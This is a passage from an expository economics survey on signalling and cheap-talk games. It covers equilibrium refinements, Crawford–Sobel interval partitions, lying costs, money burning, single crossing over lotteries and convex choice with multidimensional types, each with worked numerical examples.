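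An equilibrium with a pool solves this problem. When λ = 0.5, everyone with a taste within about 0.31 of the middle chooses 0. Someone just outside this group chooses an action about 0.06 from the middle, which leaves a small gap between the pool's action and everyone else's. The pool grows with λ, and once λ reaches 1.5 it can include everyone. Actions still never fall as t rises, and the pool is still an interval.

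### Do these rules take too much for granted?

The intuitive criterion and D1 both compare what a type could get from an unexpected signal with its equilibrium payoff. Sobel, Stole and Zapater (1990), in *Fixed-Equilibrium Rationalizability in Signaling Games*, make this explicit by letting the sender choose between an unexpected signal and a sure payment equal to its equilibrium payoff. But if the signal changes what the receiver believes, the equilibrium payoffs may no longer be available. Zeng attributes this objection to Joseph Stiglitz and develops it in Spence's market.

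Suppose one worker in a hundred is a low type and nobody gets any education, so everyone earns 1.99. Under the intuitive criterion, a high type could reveal itself by getting 0.015 units of education, because a low type who did the same would keep at most 1.985, which is less than 1.99, while a high type would keep 1.9925.

If high types did this, however, employers would conclude that anyone without education was a low type and pay them only 1. Low types would then prefer to get the 0.015 units as well. Once everybody had them, the wage would be 1.99 again, and high types would keep 1.9825, less than they had at the start. High types gain from the deviation only as long as employers revise their view of workers with education but not of workers without it.

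The objection matters most when low types are rare, because high types must still send the full separating signal, though they would not need to signal at all if there were no low types. Cho and Sobel themselves warn that adding a small probability of another type can change the outcome greatly.

One alternative is to treat a signal as a proposal to move to another complete equilibrium, in which wages and beliefs are consistent with each other. Kreps and Sobel describe a rule of this kind by George Mailath, Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara and Andrew Postlewaite, which selects pooling when low types are rare. But this rule often leaves several equilibria, and Zeng proposes a criterion called *persuasiveness* to choose among them.

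A second equilibrium can challenge an existing one only if it gives some type a higher payoff. Some of the types that pool with this type in the second equilibrium may prefer the existing one. The challenge is more persuasive if these types would still switch, one after another, once the others had switched and the receiver had updated its beliefs about those who remained.

Zeng illustrates this with workers of productivity 1, 2 and 3, who make up 35, 20 and 45 per cent of the workforce. Education costs s/θ. Three of the equilibria give workers the following payoffs.

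| Equilibrium | Productivity 1 | Productivity 2 | Productivity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types separate (Riley outcome) | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Nobody gets education | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Only the two higher types get education, in equal amounts | 1 | 1.85 | 2.13 |

D1 selects the Riley outcome, although every worker would be better off if nobody got education. Persuasiveness selects the third equilibrium, which both of its educated types prefer to the Riley outcome. Compared with nobody getting education, the third equilibrium is better for the most productive workers but worse for those of productivity 2. But if the most productive workers switched to the education they get in the third equilibrium, employers would pay workers without education only 1.36, the average productivity of the two lower types. Workers of productivity 2 would then do better to get education too, which would leave them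 with 1.85.

Zeng proves that, in games like Spence's with finitely many types and no randomising, the most persuasive equilibrium is the one that gives the highest type its largest possible payoff. The payoff of the next type down breaks any tie, and so on. In Spence's two-type market, a high type's payoff is 1.5 in the Riley outcome and 2 − p when everyone pools without education, where p is the share of low types. The most persuasive equilibrium is therefore separating if more than half the workers are low types and pooling otherwise.

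This makes the prediction depend on how common each type is, as Stiglitz's objection suggests it should. It also assumes that the receiver expects senders to coordinate on the equilibrium that high types prefer, even when it makes low types worse off. Zeng finds that some games without the structure of Spence's market have several most persuasive equilibria with different payoffs, or none.

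## Why do costless messages also divide types into intervals?

The signals so far convey information because they are costly. But when an engineer tells a manager how much money a project needs, naming a higher figure costs the engineer nothing. Economists call such messages *cheap talk*. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that cheap talk can still be informative if the two sides' interests are close enough, but the receiver can learn only which interval the type lies in.

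### Where single crossing comes from when messages are free

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the sender learns a type θ between 0 and 1 and sends a message, and the receiver then chooses a response a. Both players' payoffs depend on the response and the type, but not on the message. Each player's preferred response rises with θ, and the sender's is always higher than the receiver's.

In the standard example, the receiver wants the response a to equal the type θ, and loses (a − θ)². The sender wants the response to be higher than the type by b, the sender's *bias*, and loses (a − θ − b)².

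Every message costs every type nothing, so differences in signalling costs cannot separate the types. Single crossing has to come from the types' preferences over responses. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) assumes that if one type is indifferent between two responses, every higher type strictly prefers the higher response. The standard example satisfies this assumption because type θ prefers whichever response is closer to θ + b.

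Types therefore have to disagree about responses. Spence's workers all want the highest wage, so talk alone could not bring some of them a higher wage than others. (Senders with several traits to report can sometimes do better.)

### Why each response goes to an interval of types

The receiver's payoff is strictly concave in the response, so the receiver has one best response to each belief and never randomises. The sender can then predict the response to every message and in effect chooses from a list of responses. A sender who does not know the receiver's preferences cannot predict the response, and Kartik and colleagues give a stronger condition for that case.

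For any two responses a < a′ that occur in equilibrium, some type weakly prefers a and some type weakly prefers a′, so by continuity some type θ* is indifferent between them. By single crossing, every type below θ* strictly prefers a and every type above it strictly prefers a′. This holds for every pair of equilibrium responses, so the types that obtain a given response form an interval, and higher types never obtain lower responses. The argument is the same as for costly signals, except that the response takes the place of the signal.

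The messages don't have to be ordered. Low types could say "blue" and high types "red", or the reverse, as long as the receiver knows which is which. The types that send the same message don't have to form an interval either. Suppose types are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the middle half say "yes" and everyone else says "no". The average type is 0.5 in both groups, so in the standard example the receiver chooses 0.5 either way and no sender has a reason to switch. All types get the same response and together form a single interval, although the types that say "no" do not.

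The number of responses is also limited. Types that obtain a are no higher than θ*, so a cannot exceed the receiver's ideal response to θ*. By the same reasoning, a′ cannot be below it. The sender's ideal response for θ* also lies between a and a′, because this type is indifferent between them. The two responses are therefore at least as far apart as the two players' ideal responses to θ*, a distance of b in the standard example.

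### The boundary between two intervals

Types just below a boundary prefer the response for the lower interval and types just above it prefer the response for the upper one, so the boundary type must be indifferent. Let a(θ′, θ″) be the receiver's best response when it knows only that the type is between θ′ and θ″. If the boundaries are θ₀ = 0 < θ₁ < … < θ_N = 1, each interior one must satisfy

u_S(a(θₙ₋₁, θₙ), θₙ) = u_S(a(θₙ, θₙ₊₁), θₙ).

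These conditions are also sufficient. If the boundary types are indifferent, single crossing ensures that no other type wants to claim to be in a different interval.

In the standard example with types spread evenly, the receiver responds to each interval with its midpoint. The boundary type's ideal response, θₙ + b, must lie halfway between the two midpoints:

θₙ + b = ½ [(θₙ₋₁ + θₙ)/2 + (θₙ + θₙ₊₁)/2].

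Rearranging gives

θₙ₊₁ − θₙ = (θₙ − θₙ₋₁) + 4b,

so each interval is 4b longer than the one before it. The sender is tempted to exaggerate, and at the boundary only a long upper interval can offset this temptation, because its midpoint is then much higher than the sender wants. Low claims are more precise because a sender who wants a high response has less reason to make them falsely.

If there are N intervals and the first has length ℓ, their lengths add up to Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Since ℓ must be positive, N intervals are possible only if

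2bN(N − 1) < 1.

For b = 1/20, this means N(N − 1) < 10, which allows three intervals but not four. With three intervals, ℓ = 1/3 − 1/5 = 2/15, and the lengths are 2/15, 5/15 and 8/15. The boundaries are 2/15 and 7/15, and the receiver's responses are 1/15, 3/10 and 11/15. Type 7/15 would like a response of 31/60, which is halfway between 3/10 and 11/15.

A smaller bias allows more intervals, and a bias of 1/4 or more allows only one. *Pricing for Information Revelation in Demand Response* (Munif, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this result to households that report to an electricity operator how urgently they need power. Each household picks a level from a short menu, and each level stands for an interval of valuations. The operator can make the reports more informative by announcing in advance a tariff that brings the households' interests closer to its own.

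### Why types cannot separate

If every type revealed itself, the receiver would set a = θ, and type θ could get the response it wants by imitating type θ + b.

With costly signals, a slightly higher type can deter imitation by adding a little more of the signal, which costs it less than it would cost the type just below. Free messages offer no such deterrent. A sender refrains from claiming to be a higher type only if the response would then be higher than it wants, and the response meant for a type just above its own is never that high. Single crossing still orders the pools, but the sender's bias limits their number.

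Full revelation is still possible if types are far enough apart. Suppose the only types are 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. In Wolitzky's example the bias is 3/16, and type 0 prefers to pass for type 1/4, which reduces its loss from (3/16)² to (1/16)². With a bias of 1/10, however, the response meant for type 1/4 would be too high for type 0, so every type would tell the truth.

With the bias at 3/16, whether the four types can still form two groups, {0, 1/4} and {1/2, 3/4}, depends on how common each type is. If all are equally likely, the receiver responds with 1/8 and 5/8, and type 1/4, which wants 7/16, joins the upper group. If types 1/4 and 3/4 are each nine times as common as the other type in their group, the responses are 0.225 and 0.725, and type 1/4 stays in the lower group.

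### Coarser equilibria

If an equilibrium with N intervals exists, so does one with every smaller number of intervals. Crawford and Sobel proposed this theorem, which is correct, but Kono and Kandori (2021) found false statements in the original proof and supplied a valid one in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*.

The equilibrium with one interval is called *babbling*. The receiver ignores all messages, so the sender has no reason to make them informative, and the receiver is right to ignore them. For b = 1/20 and evenly spread types, there are three possible outcomes.

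| Intervals | Boundaries | Responses | Receiver's average loss | Sender's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.086 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2, 0.7 | 0.023 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 2/15, 7/15 | 1/15, 3/10, 11/15 | 0.016 | 0.018 |

Before the sender learns its type, both players prefer the three-interval equilibrium, and Crawford and Sobel show that the finest partition is best for both under fairly general conditions. Once the sender knows its type, it may prefer a different equilibrium. For example, type 0.5 wants a response of 0.55, and the 0.5 it gets from babbling is closer to that than the 11/15 (about 0.73) it gets from the three-interval equilibrium.

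The intuitive criterion and D1 cannot rule out babbling. Kartik (2005), in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, points out that any cheap-talk outcome can arise with every message in use, which leaves no unused messages for these rules to apply to. Ying Chen, Kartik and Sobel proposed a different test, described by Wolitzky, which an equilibrium passes if the lowest type would not gain by being able to reveal itself. For b = 1/20, type 0 wants a response of 0.05 and would get 0 by revealing itself. It prefers 0 to the 0.5 or 0.2 it gets in the one- and two-interval equilibria, but not to the 1/15 it gets with three intervals, so only the three-interval equilibrium passes.

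Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, order the messages and require both players to use monotone strategies. Under a standard regularity condition, only one equilibrium then survives the repeated removal of dominated strategies, and players who keep adjusting to each other's behaviour also reach it.

### When lying has a cost

Lying may be costly because of audits, the effort of falsifying accounts or a dislike of dishonesty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds such a cost to Crawford and Sobel's model. Each message now has a literal meaning, "my type is x", and in the standard example type θ incurs a cost of k(x − θ)² by sending it.

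Honesty is still not an equilibrium. If the receiver took claims literally, exaggerating by a small amount h would bring a benefit of about 2bh and cost only kh². All types but the lowest must therefore exaggerate in order to separate, and the receiver discounts their claims accordingly. If ρ(θ) is type θ's claim, the balance between the benefit of claiming slightly more and its cost gives

ρ′(θ) = b / [k(ρ(θ) − θ)], with ρ(0) = 0.

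This solution reaches 1, the highest possible claim, at some θ below 1. The highest types therefore pool, as they do when a costly signal has a cap.

With b = 1/20 and k = 1/4, types below about 0.8 separate and the rest all claim to be type 1. Type 0.3, for example, claims to be about 0.48. If it told the truth, the receiver would take it for type 0.14. The receiver's average loss falls from 0.016 in the best cheap-talk equilibrium to less than 0.001. The sender's average loss also falls, from 0.018 to about 0.010, including the cost of lying.

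If lying costs very little, the separating region shrinks towards zero and the types divide much as they do in cheap talk. They may all claim to be type 1 but use different words. For small enough k, every equilibrium of the kind Kartik studies has the maximum number of pools that cheap talk allows, which is three when b = 1/20. In Cho and Sobel's model only one pool can form at the cap, because every type wants the receiver to think as well of it as possible. Several can form in Kartik's model because some types would find the highest response too high.

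Kartik assumes that higher types make claims at least as high as those of lower types. The proposition about costly signals does not guarantee this, because a higher claim might lead to a lower response, and higher types mind a lower response more.

### Burning money

David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks studied a sender who can also "burn money", or visibly waste it. Burning a given amount costs every type the same. In Spence's market, equal costs would make reliable separation impossible because every worker values a raise equally. But in Crawford and Sobel's model, higher types gain more from a higher response, so they will burn more to get it.

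Kartik (2006), in *A Note On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, corrects an error in Austen-Smith and Banks's main theorem and confirms that full revelation is an equilibrium if the sender can burn enough. In the standard example, type θ burns 2bθ. A sender of type θ who imitates type θ̂ then loses

(θ̂ − θ − b)² + 2bθ̂ = (θ̂ − θ)² + b² + 2bθ,

which is smallest when θ̂ = θ. For b = 1/20, the receiver loses nothing, but the sender loses 0.0525 on average, almost three times as much as with three intervals and no burning.

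In any equilibrium with burned money, higher types never get lower responses, but they may burn less. Suppose that b = 1/20, types below 0.2 burn 0.1 and higher types burn nothing. The receiver responds with 0.1 to those who burn money and with 0.6 to everyone else. Type 0.2 wants a response of 0.25 and loses 0.1225 whether or not it burns money. Lower types prefer to burn money because 0.6 is much too high for them, and higher types prefer not to.

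All the cheap-talk equilibria also remain equilibria when the sender can burn money, since the receiver can ignore the burned money. Kartik proves that as the sender's budget shrinks to zero, every equilibrium approaches a cheap-talk partition.

### Longer conversations

A second round of talk can break the pattern of intervals. *The art of conversation* (Krishna and Morgan, 2004) extends Crawford and Sobel's model to several rounds. *Straight Talk* (Chen, Goltsman and colleagues, 2017) describes an equilibrium in which types in the middle identify themselves first, while the lowest and highest types share a message. After the shared message, a lottery that neither side can rig decides whether the conversation continues. If it does, the sender reveals which end its type belongs to. Such equilibria exist for biases up to 1/√8, or about 0.35, although a single message conveys nothing useful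 once the bias reaches 0.25.

For example, suppose b = 0.3 and types are spread evenly. In one such equilibrium, types below 0.04 and types above about 0.97 send the shared message, and the conversation continues with probability about 0.23.

| Types | Response if talk stops | Response if talk continues | Average response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| 0.04 to 0.97 | 0.51 | no second round | 0.51 |
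| Above 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.54 |

If talk stops after the shared message, the highest types get a lower response than the middle types. The highest types accept this risk because they might instead get a response of 0.99.

Single crossing still holds here. The sender's first message is a choice between lotteries over responses, and the lowest and highest types face different lotteries because they would send different messages in the second round. With quadratic losses, higher types favour lotteries with a higher average response, and the averages in the table rise with type. The realised response need not rise with type, because the lottery can end the conversation before the lowest and highest types separate.

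Chen and colleagues find that longer conversations can do better still. For biases between 1/8 and 1/√8, each extra round improves the best equilibrium in the class they study. They also construct more intricate equilibria. In one, for b = 0.2, the types divide into four intervals. Types in the first and third send one opening message, and types in the second and fourth send the other.

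## What if the response is uncertain or types differ in several ways?

A sender often cannot predict the response to a signal. Workers choose their level of education years before they know what the labour market will pay, and an adviser may not know the preferences of the person who will act on the advice. Each signal then leads to a lottery over responses. Single crossing holds for lotteries as well as for sure responses with the quadratic losses of the standard cheap-talk example, but with many other payoffs it holds only for sure responses.

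### A failure with three outcomes

Kartik and colleagues illustrate the problem with three outcomes and types between −1 and 1. Every type gets 0 from the worst outcome and 2 from the best, while type θ gets θ² + 1/2 from the middle one. The middle payoff is always between 0.5 and 1.5, so all types rank the three outcomes the same way and single crossing holds trivially.

Now compare the middle outcome with an even chance of the best and the worst, which is worth 1 to everyone. The difference is

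θ² + 1/2 − 1 = θ² − 1/2.

This is positive for types −1 and 1, who prefer the middle outcome, and negative for type 0, who prefers the gamble. If one signal led to the middle outcome and another to the gamble, the highest and lowest types would send the first signal and those between them would send the second.

This can happen even when payoffs from sure outcomes have increasing differences. In an example from the 2018 version of the paper by Kartik and colleagues, three of the types have the following payoffs.

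| Type | Worst outcome | Middle outcome | Best outcome | Even chance of worst and best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5.625 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 9 | 28 | 14 |

Each improvement in the outcome is worth more to higher types. But only type 0.5 prefers the middle outcome to the gamble.

### Which payoffs keep single crossing over lotteries?

Theorem 2 of Kartik and colleagues gives the exact answer. It applies to any *convex environment*, in which, for any two options and any weights, there is an option that gives every type the weighted average of the two payoffs. Lotteries form such an environment when people maximise their expected payoff, because a weighted coin can decide between any two lotteries. In a convex environment, single-crossing differences hold if and only if the payoff has the form

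u(a, θ) = g₁(a)f₁(θ) + g₂(a)f₂(θ) + h(θ),

where f₁ and f₂ meet two conditions described below. The functions g₁ and g₂ are two ways of valuing the options, which all types share. The weights f₁(θ) and f₂(θ) determine how much type θ cares about each, and h(θ) has no effect on choices.

Each weight may change sign at most once as the type rises, and the relative weight must shift in only one direction. If both weights are positive, this means that the ratio f₁/f₂ either never falls or never rises. More generally, the inequality

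f₁(θ)f₂(θ′) ≤ f₁(θ′)f₂(θ)

must hold for every pair of types θ < θ′, or else the reverse inequality must hold for every such pair. Kartik and colleagues call such functions *ratio ordered*, and add a condition for special cases in which the two sides are equal.

The theorem is easier to interpret when there is a lowest type and a highest type. Single crossing over lotteries then means that every type's payoff is, in effect, a mixture of theirs:

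λ(θ) × (highest type's payoff) + (1 − λ(θ)) × (lowest type's payoff),

where λ(θ) lies between 0 and 1 and never falls as θ rises. One may first have to rescale each type's payoff by a positive factor and add a constant, neither of which affects its choices.

Such mixtures satisfy single crossing. If the two extreme types rank a pair of lotteries the same way, so does every type between them. If they disagree, the preference switches once as the weight moves from one extreme type to the other. In the three-outcome example, types −1 and 1 have identical payoffs, so any mixture of them would have the same payoffs. Type 0 has different preferences, so it cannot be a mixture of the two.

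To see why nothing but a mixture will do, suppose jobs can be well paid, interesting, both or neither. The lowest type cares only about pay and the highest only about interest. Each gets 1 from a job with the feature it wants and 0 from a job without it. Consider two lotteries:

- an even chance of a job with both features and a job with neither;
- an even chance of a job that is only well paid and a job that is only interesting.

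Both extreme types expect 1/2 from either lottery, so they are indifferent. Single crossing then requires every type between them to be indifferent too. For each of these types, having both features must therefore be worth the sum of what each is worth alone, so the type's payoff is a weighted sum of the two extreme types' payoffs. The condition would fail if some type thought good pay made up for dull work, because a second feature would then add little.

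The weights must also move in one direction as the type rises. If four types, from lowest to highest, put weights of 0, 0.6, 0.4 and 1 on interest and the rest on pay, the second and fourth would choose the interesting job over the well-paid one, and the first and third would not.

### Why quadratic loss is special

Quadratic loss has the required form because

−(a − θ)² = 2θa − a² − θ².

Under quadratic loss, −(a − θ)², the type θ multiplies a but not a², so the difference in expected utility between any two lotteries over a is linear in θ and changes sign at most once. Each type needs to know only a lottery's mean and variance to evaluate it. Kartik and colleagues prove that, with at least three types, no other power of the distance between a and θ gives single crossing for every pair of lotteries.

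Under fourth-power loss, for example, each type prefers whichever sure response is closer to θ, as under quadratic loss. But the choice may instead be between two lotteries. A coin toss gives −1 or 1 with equal probability. A long shot gives 0 with probability 7/8, and −2 and 2 with probability 1/16 each.

| Type | Expected loss from the coin toss | Expected loss from the long shot |
|---|---|---|
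| −1 | 8 | 6 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 8 | 6 |

The long shot is better for the outer types and worse for the middle one.

### Cheap talk when the receiver's preferences are unknown

These lotteries can arise in cheap talk even if the receiver never randomises. Suppose the receiver wants the response to equal ψ₁ + ψ₂θ and knows ψ₁ and ψ₂, but the sender knows only their probability distribution. To the sender, each message then leads to a lottery over responses.

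If the sender's payoff has strict single crossing over lotteries, then the types that send each message form an interval in every equilibrium where no two messages are equally good for all types. Kartik and colleagues also prove a converse. If three types strictly violate single crossing for some pair of lotteries, then some probabilities for θ, ψ₁ and ψ₂ produce an equilibrium in which the types that send some message do not form an interval.

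For example, suppose type 1 is three times as common as type −1, and both say "extreme", while type 0 says "moderate". After "extreme", the receiver expects θ to be 0.5 and chooses ψ₁ + 0.5ψ₂. After "moderate", the receiver chooses ψ₁. Suppose also that ψ₁ has the same distribution as the coin toss, and ψ₁ + 0.5ψ₂ the same distribution as the long shot. Then, with a fourth-power loss, each type strictly prefers its own message.

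The requirement can be unnecessary when the sender is less uncertain about the receiver. Suppose the receiver wants the response to equal θ + ψ, and the sender is unsure only of ψ. A message that makes the receiver expect a higher type then shifts the whole lottery over responses up by a fixed amount. In that case, strictly increasing differences in type and response are enough to ensure that the types sending each message form an interval.

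Uncertainty about the receiver can also make talk informative when it otherwise would not be. In the three-outcome example, all types want the best outcome, so if each message led to a sure outcome, they would all send the one that led to the best. But they disagree about the gamble, so they may send different messages if one leads to the gamble and the other to the middle outcome. Daniel Seidmann constructed an equilibrium of this general kind in 1990, in which the types in one pool do not form an interval. Kartik and colleagues attribute the gap in that pool to a failure of single crossing over lotteries.

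### Averaging over an unknown state

Quah and Strulovici consider a different kind of uncertainty, in which the gain from a higher action depends on both the type and an unknown state of the world, such as a boom or a recession. The gain has the single-crossing property in each state. They ask what conditions ensure that the expected gain has it too, whatever the probabilities of the states.

Let f(θ) be the gain in a boom and g(θ) the gain in a recession. Quah and Strulovici's condition, *signed-ratio monotonicity*, concerns types for which the two gains have opposite signs. If f(θ) > 0 and g(θ) < 0, then for every higher type θ′

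−g(θ)/f(θ) ≥ −g(θ′)/f(θ′).

The same must hold with f and g exchanged. They prove that every sum of f and g with nonnegative weights has the single-crossing property if and only if this condition holds.

A type breaks even when the weight on the boom, relative to the recession, equals −g/f. If a higher type needed a larger weight to break even, then at a weight between the two, the lower type would expect a gain and the higher type a loss.

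For example, suppose the earlier course brings three workers of rising ability gains of −1, 2 and 1 in a boom, but each of them loses 1.5 by taking it in a recession. The ratio of recession loss to boom gain rises from 0.75 for the middle worker to 1.5 for the most able, so the condition fails. If booms and recessions are equally likely, only the middle worker takes the course.

Now suppose the gains are 4, 3 and 4 in a boom and −2, −1 and 1 in a recession. The boom gains do not rise steadily, but the ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.33 and then becomes negative, so the condition holds. Whatever the odds of a boom, if one worker gains from the course on average, so does every more able worker. With more than two states, checking the condition for every pair is enough.

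Quah and Strulovici use the result to study a monopolist who must choose output before knowing demand. A fall in marginal cost makes extra output more profitable at every level of demand, so a firm that maximises expected profit produces more. A risk-averse firm instead maximises the expected utility of profit. The utility of profit need not have increasing differences, because lower costs also change how much the firm values additional profit. The firm still produces more if it becomes less averse to any given risk as it gets richer, and if stronger demand raises the price and makes the price proportionally less sensitive to output.

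Their condition is easier to satisfy than that of Kartik and colleagues in one respect, because it only requires adding terms weighted by probabilities, which are never negative. Comparing two lotteries also requires subtraction. In the three-outcome example, the middle outcome is better than the worst by θ² + 1/2, and the best is better than the worst by 2. Both numbers are positive for every type, so adding them with any nonnegative weights, not both zero, gives a positive number too. But comparing the middle outcome with the gamble means subtracting half of the second number from the first, which gives θ² − 1/2.

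Which approach is more useful depends on how much is known about the lotteries. Applying Quah and Strulovici's condition in a signalling game requires knowing how each signal and state together determine the response, which may depend on the equilibrium. Kartik and colleagues avoid this requirement by restricting the sender's payoff directly, but they must rule out failures of single crossing for every possible lottery, including many that may never arise.

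### Adding up payoffs over time

Discounted sums create the same difficulty, with dates in place of states and discount factors in place of probabilities. Kartik and colleagues give an example in which types differ only in patience. One stream pays 1 in the first period and 6 in the third, and another pays 5 in the second. A payment in period t is worth δᵗ times its amount, where δ is the discount factor.

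| Discount factor | Value of 1 in period one and 6 in period three | Value of 5 in period two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 1.90 | 1.80 |

Impatient people choose the split stream for its early payment, patient people choose it for its late payment, and those in between prefer the single payment. The types choosing each option would form an interval if the weight on period t were a constant minus θt, because each type's weights would then combine the same two functions of time.

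Starkov (2022), in *Only Time Will Tell*, faces this problem in a model of repeated signalling. The sender acts in each of many very short periods, and the receiver updates its beliefs and responds after each action. Each action affects the sender's payoff immediately and, through reputation, in all later periods. Single crossing in each period does not ensure single crossing in the total payoff, and Starkov notes that Quah and Strulovici's solutions do not apply here. The paper instead assumes that, for any two strategies that are optimal for some type, the difference in total expected payoff changes sign at most once. This condition can be hard to check, but Starkov verifies it in models of bargaining, pricing and education.

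Even with this assumption, the types separate much less than in Spence's model. Suppose a day at college proved that a student was able. Employers would hire the student the next day, so the proof would take only a day of study and less able students would enrol as well. Spence's workers can separate because employers see their completed education and cannot interrupt it with an early offer.

Starkov finds that costly signalling can then work only through attrition. The lowest type randomises between revealing itself and continuing to imitate the higher types, which all keep pooling. As a student stays at college, employers grow more confident that the student is not the lowest type, but they never become certain, and staying does not help them tell the higher types apart.

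This result assumes finitely many types and a receiver who never reconsiders a type after ruling it out. If the receiver could become suspicious again, able senders might have to keep signalling to protect their good reputation, and full separation would be possible.

### From intervals to convex sets

So far types have differed in a single trait. If workers differ in both ability and patience, each type is a point in a plane. The types no longer have a single ranking, but we can still ask whether pools have gaps. A set is *convex* if it contains the line segment between any two of its points, so convex sets generalize intervals to several dimensions.

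In *Convex Choice*, Kartik and Kleiner (2025) define a payoff as having *convex choice* if, for every menu and every option on it, the types that strictly prefer that option to all others form a convex set. Under this condition, if two workers strictly prefer the same degree, so does a worker with their average ability and average patience. It is enough to check menus of two options, because the types that strictly prefer an option to several others are the intersection of the sets that prefer it to each one, and the intersection of convex sets is convex.

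The corresponding condition on payoffs is *directional single crossing*. For any two options, a straight line must separate the types that prefer one from those that prefer the other, and the line's slope may differ for each pair of options. With more than two traits, a flat surface replaces the line. Kartik and Kleiner prove that this condition implies convex choice and that a strict violation of the condition rules out convex choice.

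Suppose a sender with two traits wants the receiver's two-part response to be as close as possible to its type. If the sender measures closeness by straight-line distance, the types equally far from two responses form a straight line, so the types that prefer each response form a convex set. If the sender adds up the gaps in the two dimensions instead, the set may not be convex. For example, types (1.4, 0) and (0.4, 3) both prefer the response (0, 0) to (2, 1), but the type halfway between them, (0.9, 1.5), prefers (2, 1), because its total gap is 1.6 from (2, 1) and 2.4 from (0, 0).

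Convex choice ensures that pools in costly signalling and cheap talk are convex, apart from complications due to indifference. It does not ensure that a type with more of both traits sends a higher signal, or even that the types making the same choice form an interval along a rising sequence of types. Suppose workers study law if their ability exceeds their patience and medicine otherwise. A straight line separates the two groups, so both are convex. Three workers with ability and patience of (2, 1), (3, 4) and (6, 5) have successively more of both traits, yet the first and third study law and the second studies medicine.

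### When it is enough to check nearby types

When types differ in one trait, strict single crossing means it is enough to check that no type gains by imitating a neighbour. Convex choice makes the same check sufficient along every straight line between two types when they differ in several traits.

Kartik and Kleiner give an example of what can go wrong without it. Types run from 0 to 1. Those strictly between 1/3 and 2/3 prefer option y, and all others prefer x. Suppose types up to 1/3 get x and all higher types get y. Types near the boundary at 1/3 get the option they prefer, so none of them wants to switch. Type 0.9 would rather have x, but its close neighbours all get y, so it cannot gain by imitating them. The local constraints therefore hold, even though type 0.9 would gain by imitating type 0.

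They prove that the local constraints along any line of types imply all the others on that line if and only if convex choice and a mild condition on indifference both hold. We can then compare two types by moving from one to the other in small steps, as we can when types differ in a single trait.

Local constraints can be sufficient under a weaker condition if they are checked over the whole plane. Suppose types inside a small disc prefer y, and those in the ring around it prefer x. A line across the disc has the same pattern as the example above, but any two types in the ring can also be joined by a path that stays in the ring. If one of them gets x and the other gets y, the assignment changes somewhere along that path, and a type there would gain by imitating a close neighbour. In the newest version of their paper, Kartik and Kleiner call this weaker property *connected choice*. They consider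 it less useful because it usually requires checking infinitely many curved paths between two types instead of a single straight line.

### Lotteries when types have several traits

Convex choice over lotteries is much more demanding. Kartik and Kleiner show that, under some regularity conditions, it leaves only two possibilities.

- Preferences are in effect one-dimensional. The traits matter only through a single weighted sum, such as twice a worker's ability plus their patience.
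- Preferences are *affine* in type. With two traits, this means that one can write the payoff as v₁(a)θ₁ + v₂(a)θ₂ + w(a), so that each trait has a constant marginal effect for any given option.

One version of the result assumes that the traits can take any real value, that payoffs vary smoothly with them, and that no type is indifferent among all the options. Another version allows a limited range of traits but requires, among other things, that everyone strictly prefer some option to another, as they do when options include money.

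This is because lotteries let us combine comparisons. Take two pairs of options whose lines of indifferent types cross at a point. For any other type, we can weight the two payoff differences so that they sum to zero. The weighted sum is also zero for the type at the crossing point, since both differences are zero there. Directional single crossing then requires the sum to be zero along the line between the two types. The ratio of the two differences must therefore be constant along every line from the crossing point. With smooth payoffs, this ratio must equal the ratio of two linear functions, and we can rescale each type's payoff to make both differences linear.

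For example, suppose workers have two skills, θ₁ and θ₂, and a job uses them in amounts a₁ and a₂. If pay equals output, a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂, the payoff is affine. If pay equals the square of output, workers still rank sure jobs by output, so choice among them remains convex. Now compare a job that uses 0.6 of each skill with a lottery that gives equal chances of two specialised jobs, one using a full unit of the first skill and the other a full unit of the second.

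| Worker's skills | Expected pay from the lottery | Pay from the mixed job |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.36 |

Both specialists prefer the lottery, but the worker halfway between them prefers the mixed job. With only one skill, squaring output would not cause this problem.

Kartik and Kleiner report that here too, if payoffs depend only on the distance between the response and the type, essentially only quadratic loss qualifies, although the dimensions may have different weights. Economists often assume affine payoffs when they design contracts for people with several hidden traits. Kartik and Kleiner's result suggests that when lotteries matter and people have several traits, other payoffs will rarely allow a simple description of the incentive constraints.

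### When a second trait muddles the signal

The receiver may still learn little from convex pools about the trait it cares about. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, study senders who differ in two ways. The *natural action* is what a sender would do with no reason to signal, and *gaming ability* determines how easily the sender can raise the action above that level.

A simplified example shows how the two become mixed up. Suppose an applicant with natural test score n and gaming ability g can reach a score of s at a cost of (s − n)²/(2g), and each extra point is worth k. The marginal cost is (s − n)/g. It falls as either trait rises, so for each trait on its own the Spence–Mirrlees condition holds. The applicant raises the score until the marginal cost equals k, which gives

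s = n + kg.

Applicants with the same score lie on a straight line, so each pool is convex. But a college cannot tell whether a high score reflects a high natural score or high gaming ability. Suppose one applicant has a natural score of 3 and a gaming ability of 1, and another has a natural score of 1 and a gaming ability of 3. When k is 0.5, the first scores 3.5 and the second scores 2.5. When k is 2, the first scores 5 and the second scores 7, so their order reverses.

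If the two traits are uncorrelated and vary equally across applicants, natural scores account for 80 per cent of the variance in test scores when k is 0.5, but only 20 per cent when k is 2. In Frankel and Kartik's equilibrium model, too, actions reveal more about gaming ability and less about natural actions as the stakes rise or the signal becomes easier to manipulate.

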